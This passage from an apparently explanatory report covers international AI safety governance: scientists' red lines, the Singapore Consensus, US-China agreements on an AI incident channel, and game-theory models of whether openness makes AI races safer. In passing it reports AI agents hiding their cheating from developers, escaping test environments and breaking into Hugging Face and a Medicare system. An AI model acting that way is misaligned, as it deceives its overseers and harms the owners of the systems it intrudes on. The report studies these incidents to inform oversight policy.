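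Scientists have gone further when speaking only for themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to its website. Participants have included Hinton and Bengio from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

In Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists signed a list of red lines under which developers should not build systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Venice they proposed that developers prove to their own governments that a system will not cross these lines, and that countries could make market access depend on compliance with global standards. They also asked states to prepare for AI emergencies and called for research on verification,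 as AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* summarises. In Shanghai they addressed misaligned AI systems.

These statements are much more specific than anything governments have signed together, partly because the signatories do not have to carry them out. But there is still no measure of when a system has crossed a red line. OpenAI's agents arguably crossed the one on deception when they hid their cheating in July, but so did models in earlier laboratory experiments. The dialogues do not appear to have issued a statement in 2026, when a judgment on whether the line had been crossed would have been most useful.

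The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities. Researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions wrote the first version in 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers the control of highly capable systems and has a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. They include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and interruptibility, which means making sure that people can stop it. These two ideas are modest, but stricter limits on access might have prevented some of the summer's break-ins.

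The same people appear in many of these groups. Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Bengio has taken part in almost all of the projects described here. Agreement between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no people in common.

### What difference the reports have made

Citations of the Safety Report are easy to find. For example, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board lists the first edition as a further resource in the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception*. It is harder to show that the report led a government or company to do something it would not otherwise have done.

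The summit texts show little sign of a shared scientific view, including the New Delhi Declaration, which governments adopted soon after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out. At a session in New Delhi on 20 February, Bengio warned in particular about agents that run for long periods, hold credentials, use the internet and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Nobody had a duty to act on his warning, and less than five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in much the way he had described.

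Governments received the UN panel's first report before the Global Dialogue, but in the consultations for that meeting their top priority was help with building their own AI capacity. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups ranked safety first. The Call for Control came out on the same day as the panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack. The attack had been public since July, so it probably influenced the leaders more than the brief did.

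Model testing seems to have influenced the Safety Report more than the report has influenced testing. UK AISI was already testing models before the first interim report appeared in May 2024, and the Safety Report now uses the institute's results as evidence.

The strongest evidence of influence is in law. Chinese rules reportedly adopt the reports' risk categories, and the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess all have close counterparts in the Safety Report. But Bengio also helped draft the code's safety chapter, and he and his colleagues might well have chosen the same four risks even if no summit had commissioned a report.

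## What can the United States and China agree to tell each other?

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep talking about the technology's risks and benefits. Both governments confirm this in writing. American officials also describe an agreement to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, but it does not appear in the Chinese account.

### Why these two governments matter most

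Nearly all frontier models come from American or Chinese developers, so a strict testing agreement among all other governments would not cover most of them. Other governments have some influence, because a developer that wants European customers must follow EU law. They have much less influence over models that a company runs only internally, such as the agents behind the summer's break-ins.

Neither Washington nor Beijing signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. AI100, a Stanford University project, published its first general report in five years on 10 November 2026. It concludes that rules against AI's dangers are possible only if the two countries cooperate. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that the project is pessimistic about such cooperation because both countries treat AI as a contest they must win. The project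 also judges that the summit declarations have no legal force and no effect on norms. The judgment about norms seems too harsh, since the EU's code of practice built on commitments made at the summits.

### The record before 2026

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. On 14 May 2024, officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and they issued no joint statement. But at the UN that year, each government backed the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries develop their own AI.

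The most specific understanding between the United States and China dates from November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither country was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision, and they didn't agree on a way to check it.

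### Three meetings in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) began with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the two countries. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, with Washington emphasising deals and Beijing emphasising a doctrine for the whole relationship. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and judged that the meeting had helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic.

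Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced the incident channel and the formal dialogue. The two governments announced them in almost identical words, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The obvious difference is the White House's use of "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for the technology. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). However, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel therefore seems to rest on two parallel announcements, and each government could interpret its own as it likes.

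The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not attribute the phrase to a speaker. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Neither government appears to have named any specific guardrails.

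The claim about military AI comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this. The Chinese foreign ministry reported only that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

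| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Dialogue, September | An SI Dialogue on risks and benefits, next exchange by November | An AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, next exchange in November |
| Name of the technology, September | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The official text keeps "AI" |
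| General safeguards, November | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Military decisions, November | A human involved in every major military operation | No specific limits |

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. In the interview he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase could cover every target a drone selects, while the second might cover little more than the start of an offensive. Centrum.cz raises the similar question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how compliance would be monitored.

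Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose reading. In September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. The new understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear one, but it is weaker evidence of agreement because only one side reports it.

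### The incident channel and the Cold War hotline

In mid-November the channel was not yet operating. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, had discussed it in September, but the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources cited by VOA (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents. A week later, the public still did not know what counted as an "incident", who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

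The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. The answer matters because the two countries would need different contacts for each. A cyber agency can trace an intrusion, but a finance ministry would be the natural contact for a crash.

The strongest argument for the channel is that one country's AI agent might break into the other's sensitive systems. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. If an American agent under test entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might retaliate. American officials could use the channel to quickly tell them which company owned the agent, which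 addresses it was using and when the company would shut it down.

The Cold War hotline had a similar purpose. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct link in August 1963. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate accurately and think before replying. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, near a Soviet fleet that was already on alert because of the Arab-Israeli war. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have mistaken the flight for the start of an American intervention.

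The hotline did not limit what either side built. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the line opened and about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The first limits on long-range missiles came from separate negotiations that ended in 1972. In 1971, eight years after the line opened, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Washington and Beijing have not built a similar line for AI or defined what should go through it, but they could make a similar promise about AI agents without waiting eight years.

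A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials replied that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. If one government declined a call about a rogue AI agent, the other could see the silence as hostile.

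A warning about an AI incident is harder to send than Johnson's message. Johnson knew where his aircraft were, but a government may not know what a company's agents are doing. Nobody could have sent a warning about the Medicare breach over a hotline before OpenAI noticed it. The recipient may also doubt the warning, since a state that had ordered an attack could also blame a malfunction. The warning would be more convincing if the intrusion stopped when the sender said it would.

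### Global rules and national interests

Washington rejects global regulation mainly because it believes AI is worth too much to put at risk. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and said in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good", although it has some bad elements that need watching. He would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also thinks the winner of the AI race wins everything. If so, any rule that slows the leader could do it great harm.

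Bessent also says that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This argument has some merit, because a defender with a better model can find and repair weaknesses first. But the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's agents, so an American lead does not protect against accidents at American companies. Washington rejects a world regulator but wants a warning channel with China. These positions are consistent because the channel does not restrict what American companies may build.

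China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for countries of every size to have an equal say and supported talks within the UN on a new international institution. This appeals to governments that use AI without building frontier models and have had little influence at smaller meetings. Xi repeated in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

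The Chinese government has also set up its own forums. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at its yearly Shanghai conference in July 2025, and the founding members signed the agreement there a year later. At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators claimed that these partnerships had alarmed Washington into seeking talks, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because the two governments had already agreed on a dialogue in May.

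China's position also serves its interests. It can expect more support among the UN's 193 members than in the G7, to which it does not belong, and the new organisation it founded gives it influence over the agenda. A government can sincerely want rules that benefit it, so a better test of China's sincerity is whether that organisation asks Chinese developers to disclose anything about their most capable models.

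The incident channel avoids the dispute over global rules because it involves only two governments, which is a drawback for other countries. If an American agent broke into a hospital network in Kenya, Kenya would not be part of the channel, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to use it.

### Chips and supply chains

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States took two steps to protect its lead over China. On 15 November it and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that the State Department says was not meant to isolate any one country. Asked about the declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological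 lines.

The next day, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s and were trying to build their own chips.

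These measures did not stop the meeting, and Bessent argues that safety talks have nothing to do with competition. He is probably right about a bare warning that an agent has escaped, because a rival would learn little from it. But a fuller report could help a rival. If a Chinese model caused an incident while running on rented chips abroad, American officials could learn from an honest account which loophole to close next. An American company would likewise hesitate to explain how its newest agent got past its safeguards. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep warnings short while the chip controls last.

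The American restrictions may also affect how Beijing interprets safety proposals. A limit on training dangerous models would look to Chinese officials like another way to keep China behind, even if American officials were sincere. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

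### What they could tell each other next

The most promising subject after incidents is testing. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the next dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments have different rules to compare. China requires security assessments and registration for many public AI services before launch, while American developers can choose whether to give federal agencies early access.

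The United States and China would each lose little by exchanging general test methods, and China could gain more because it is not a member of the Network. The two governments could start with methods for keeping agents inside a test environment, since a failure can harm both countries and the methods reveal little about how to build a better model. They are much less likely to share test results for their most capable unreleased systems, because the results would show a rival exactly how far ahead or behind it was.

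The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, with He and Bessent leading the two sides, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government appears to have published any results by early December.

Trump expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (ETV Bharat, *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit*, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting since May. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the American hosts have cut back the summit's agenda, which should leave the two leaders more time for their own business. But they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, and both will take up time they could spend on AI.

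## Does openness between rivals make an AI race safer?

Openness makes a race safer when it shows each rival that the other is being careful, but it can push both to cut corners on safety when it shows only how close the other is to winning. Game theorists, who study choices that depend on what others choose, have modelled both effects. Their models cannot predict what a particular company will do, but they help distinguish disclosures that calm a race from those that might speed it up.

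### Two developers who would rather be careful

Suppose developers A and B each choose between careful and fast development without seeing the other's choice. The table shows A's results, where a higher number is better. B's results mirror A's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4 | 0 |
| A is fast | 3 | 2 |

A does best if both are careful, because the danger is low and neither falls behind. If only A is careful, it does worst, because B wins the race and may still cause a disaster.

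Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful. On average, care is then worth 4p to A, and speed is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Care is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. If A is only 60% sure that B will be careful, it will race, and B will do the same if it has the same doubts, although each would prefer both to be careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Evidence that raised each side's confidence from 60% to 70% would be enough for both to choose care.

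At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks as the starting point for a model of when firms stop. The remarks are weak evidence that either company would pause, however, because a company that intended to race whatever its rivals did could say the same.

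A small change in the numbers removes the benefit of openness. If being fast against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, speed is worth more (3p + 2) than care (4p) for every possible p. Each developer then races even if it is certain the other will be careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between states as one, on the assumption that a state's security depends on how far its AI capability exceeds its rival's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The smaller the advantage, the less a country gains by racing. Whether openness can help therefore depends partly on how much a country loses by coming second.

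### How knowledge can raise the risk

The best-known argument against openness comes from three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model uses these quantities:

- *Capability* (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
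- *Safety* (s) is the team's choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- The team with the highest *score*, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore cost speed.
- *Enmity* (e), from 0 to 1, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Only the winner builds the AI, so the probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

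In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, each team considers a rival's victory no better than a disaster. In the first case, neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, it overtakes its rival in an extra fraction ε of cases. Each extra win is worth s, so the team gains εs. But a disaster becomes more likely by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss at s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

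Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A stronger team can take more precautions and still compete, so suppose each team sets its safety level at s = kc, where k is a constant. The stronger team then wins, so a team with capability c wins with probability c. Cutting safety by ε lets a team overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. The gain is kc × ε/(1 − k), and the loss is εc. These are equal when k = 1/2. The better of two random capabilities averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3, and the risk is about 67%.

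Finally, suppose both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team thinks a loss is as bad as a disaster, so it will give up almost all its precautions for a chance of winning. To stay ahead, the stronger team must keep its safety level no higher than the gap between their capabilities. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so the winner's safety again averages 1/3 and the risk is again about 67%.

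These results match the general formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, but they do not quite support Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In this example, the whole increase from 50% to 67% comes from each team learning its own capability, and learning the rival's adds nothing. The formulas give different patterns for other values.

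| Spread of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only itself | Risk if both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capability varies more between teams, cutting corners matters less and the risk falls in every column. But openness between the teams raises the risk from 33% to 42% in this case, because a strong team that would have felt secure may discover that its rival is just behind. With less enmity, openness lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The weaker team would rather lose to a safe winner than win recklessly, so a leader that can see it is well ahead has less reason to hurry.

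Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but governments cannot choose it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI teams effectively didn't know their own capability because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their models constantly and have a good idea of what the models can do. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns. Which of them is safer depends on how much the rivals fear losing and how much they gain by cutting corners.

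Adding competitors also raises the risk. With µ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to three raises it from 67% to 75%, whether or not the teams can see each other's capabilities.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Research rarely works like that, because a weaker team sometimes finds the right idea first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model, but a higher score improves a state's chances instead of guaranteeing victory. A state's probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−mL)), where L is its lead in score over its rival and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

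States stay careful when m is low, because giving up precautions only slightly improves their chance of winning, but when m is high, being slightly less safe can decide the race.

Knowing the rival's capability has two opposite effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little chance of winning and the stronger one has little risk of losing. States that discover they are nearly level cut corners to get ahead. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9), public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. At that threshold, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. If luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues apply again, and at these values they give a risk of about 49% with or without openness. Openness may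 therefore add little risk even in a very decisive race.

Whether discovering a wide gap calms rivals depends on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a dangerous technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their review of earlier models that a wide gap can increase the risk between bitter enemies.

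Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter too, because both sides run dangerous tests. This raises the risk whatever the states know about each other, because each state bears the full burden of its precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This version resembles AI development more closely, because the break-ins of 2026 involved models from several developers, none of which had won a race.

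Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a Cold War missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many long-range missiles his factories were making. The American government believed it was behind and hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the United States kept building after it discovered it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it is doubtful that disclosure would have prevented the race.

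The space race illustrates the opposite danger. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the cases differed in many ways besides the information rivals had.

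Nobody can measure m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when researchers can predict their progress, as American and British scientists working on the atomic bomb could by 1942. If developers know how much they will gain from another round of training, sacrificing a little safety looks more worthwhile. A company that comes second can still sell its models and may lead again a few months later, so enmity between companies is probably well below the maximum. States that see AI as a source of military power, such as the United States and China, have more to fear from losing.

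### Rivals who can watch and respond

The models so far let each side choose its level of safety only once. Real developers can slow down, see what others do, and speed up again. This gives openness another use, because a developer may be willing to slow down first if it knows that its rival will quickly see this and follow.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each permanently stop developing a technology. Further development creates the danger, so if both stop, they keep their existing profits and face no new risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that the other will stop too. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

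Faster detection does not always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When the firms trust each other only moderately, each may prefer to wait until the other has stopped. A firm loses little by waiting when detection is quick, so a little more transparency can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Once detection is fast enough, that equilibrium becomes possible again.

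In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies "pace the frontier" by slowing development until safety research catches up. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools this would require. Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), addresses Amodei's proposal. In the model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research.

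A numerical example shows how much the danger matters. Let one unit of time be the time a firm needs at full speed to gain one unit of capability. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is constant whenever development is ahead of safety. The formulas of Fudenberg and Koh then give three outcomes:

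- If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, a safe pace is stable and an all-out race is not.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. This delay lets a firm build a lead before its rival can react. At a hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3 (how heavily the firms discount future profits), the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is shorter than about 0.27 units of time. In that time, a firm racing against a rival that stood still would raise its profits by about 70%. Openness matters most when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below that range, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace however short the delay, and above it, they can do so however long the delay.

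In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is safer when it can see its rival's capability, which seems to contradict the warning of Armstrong and colleagues. In *Racing to the Precipice*, capability is fixed, so seeing a rival's capability shows a team only how hard it has to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability grows with a firm's speed, so watching it shows whether the rival has slowed down. Governments that want firms to be able to see this would need regular reports on the models companies use internally. A league table published at each release comes too late for this purpose and draws attention to who is winning.

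In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which gives some support to the hope that seeing a rival develop safely encourages others to do the same. But players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, so openness may make a rival more reckless if it shows them that they are losing.

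*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI language models play a similar game. A safe move costs money and takes a player one step forward, while an unsafe move takes the player one and a half steps forward but makes a setback more likely if that player wins. The frontier models followed more extreme strategies than human players, so they are a poor substitute for people in such experiments. The game also differs from a real AI race because the setback affects only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. A more direct test of openness would show some players their rival's position and hide it from others.

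### Which kinds of information help?

Bostrom, one of the three researchers behind *Racing to the Precipice*, later examined different kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He is most worried about developers sharing scientific methods and source code, because more of them will be close to the front if everyone has the same algorithms. Suppose a leading developer needs six months to add controls to a nearly finished system. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but in a close race a less careful rival may overtake it. The leader also could not stay ahead with a safe design that ran much more slowly than an unsafe one. Bostrom thinks this sharing does less harm early in development, since the information will have spread by the end anyway.

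The disclosures that governments now seek mostly concern other things.

| Kind of information | Example | Likely effect on a race | When it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores, progress of internal models | Mixed | Rivals are close, hate losing, and can win by a small lead |
| Safety methods | Ways to keep an agent inside a test environment | Safer | The method also makes models more capable |
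| Safety effort | Tests done, releases delayed, staff and computing power spent on safety | Safer if rivals prefer mutual care | It reveals that a rival is cutting corners |
| Incidents | An agent's escape and how it happened | Safer if a developer's own care would reduce the danger | It also reveals a valuable new ability or attack |

Openness about capabilities is the hardest case. Bostrom expects it to help governments and societies prepare, but also to intensify the race in some circumstances. Governments can get much of the benefit at less risk if developers disclose their capabilities only to bodies that are not competing, such as the EU's AI Office or the government of a country that builds no frontier models. This works only if the information doesn't leak.

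The case for sharing safety methods is much stronger. If a shared method halves the speed that developers lose by taking precautions, the effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is the same as doubling the spread of capability, because only the ratio between the two matters. At the highest level of enmity, the risk falls from 67% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both know everything. These figures account for teams using some of the improvement to go faster.

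Bostrom gives another reason to involve outsiders in safety work. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about what their systems can do but much less about whether those systems are safe, so it is easier for developers to deceive themselves about safety. He considers openness about safety methods clearly good as long as it does not reveal too much else. *The IAEA Solution* describes how a leader can also bargain with what it knows, through a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides would lose by breaking it.

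The developers in the opening example lack information about each other's safety effort. *Racing to the Precipice* barely covers this, because each team can work out its rival's precautions by assuming that the rival behaves rationally. Real companies cannot do this, so a credible report that a rival had delayed a release to finish its tests could be more useful to them than any test score. But a report that the rival had skipped the tests would reduce trust, and if A's confidence in B falls from 70% to 60%, A starts to race. By the time Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, several competitors had already publicly weakened their safety frameworks. Disclosing safety effort therefore works best alongside a minimum standard, which ensures that developers have some precautions to report.

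The effect of incident reports depends on whether they lead a developer to think its own haste adds to the danger. Suppose A concludes from an incident that its haste would add to the danger whatever B does. In the opening table, both of A's results for fast development then fall by 1, to 2 and 1. Being careful is now A's better choice if p is above one-third, instead of two-thirds, so A needs much less confidence in B. Suppose instead A concludes that B's haste alone is enough to cause a disaster. Both of A's results in the column where B is fast then fall by 1, to −1 if A is careful and 1 if A is fast. The threshold stays at two-thirds, because A suffers the extra harm whether it is careful or not.

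*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this second argument in a more general form. If a disaster would hurt every player equally, its size does not affect any player's decision to wait or go ahead, so frightening news would not slow the race at all. This conclusion seems too pessimistic for the leading developer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader can reduce it by pausing, and a higher hazard makes a safe pace easier to sustain. The conclusion also seems too pessimistic for the kind of incident that has happened so far. After reading a report on how an agent escaped from a test environment, any developer can fix the same fault in its own.

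Openness about goals and ownership could reduce enmity between rivals. Bostrom suggests that competitors hold shares in each other, do joint research or pledge to cooperate, so that each still gains if another succeeds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged, whatever the teams know, so reducing enmity is a safer aim for diplomacy than disclosing capabilities.

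### Regulators, the public and false information

None of these race models includes a regulator, although one could greatly change the results. If a regulator could force every team in *Racing to the Precipice* to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk of disaster would be no more than 20%, however much the teams knew about each other. The regulator would need to know a lot about the teams' capabilities and precautions to enforce this. Disclosures that make an unregulated race more dangerous may therefore be necessary for regulation. This is a good reason to judge transparency rules together with the powers of whoever receives the information.

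The models also leave out public pressure. In them, a careless developer suffers only if there is a disaster, but a real developer may also lose customers, staff or political support once people learn what it has done. The break-ins of summer 2026 led to government proposals within months, which would have been impossible if the break-ins had stayed secret. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race encourages secrecy and so makes robust public debate about the dangers harder. A race can therefore remove public pressure that would otherwise restrain it.

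Most of the models also fix in advance what each side knows, but Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that states may choose what to share and may spy on each other. A developer in the lead might publish its results to discourage the others, while one close behind might hide its progress. Voluntary disclosures would then be a misleading sample of rivals' progress.

A rival can also lie. Khrushchev publicly exaggerated the Soviet missile force, and this made the arms race worse because the Americans believed him. Soviet leaders could have let inspectors count the missiles, but this would have exposed their weakness and possibly the missiles' locations.

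## Can anyone check that what is disclosed is true?

Outsiders can check much of what an AI company discloses if the company gives them access, but nobody can yet reliably confirm that a rival state is not secretly training a dangerous model. In both cases, an inspector who can confirm a claim usually learns other things as well, which was also the problem Soviet leaders had with missile inspections.

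### Why states refuse inspections

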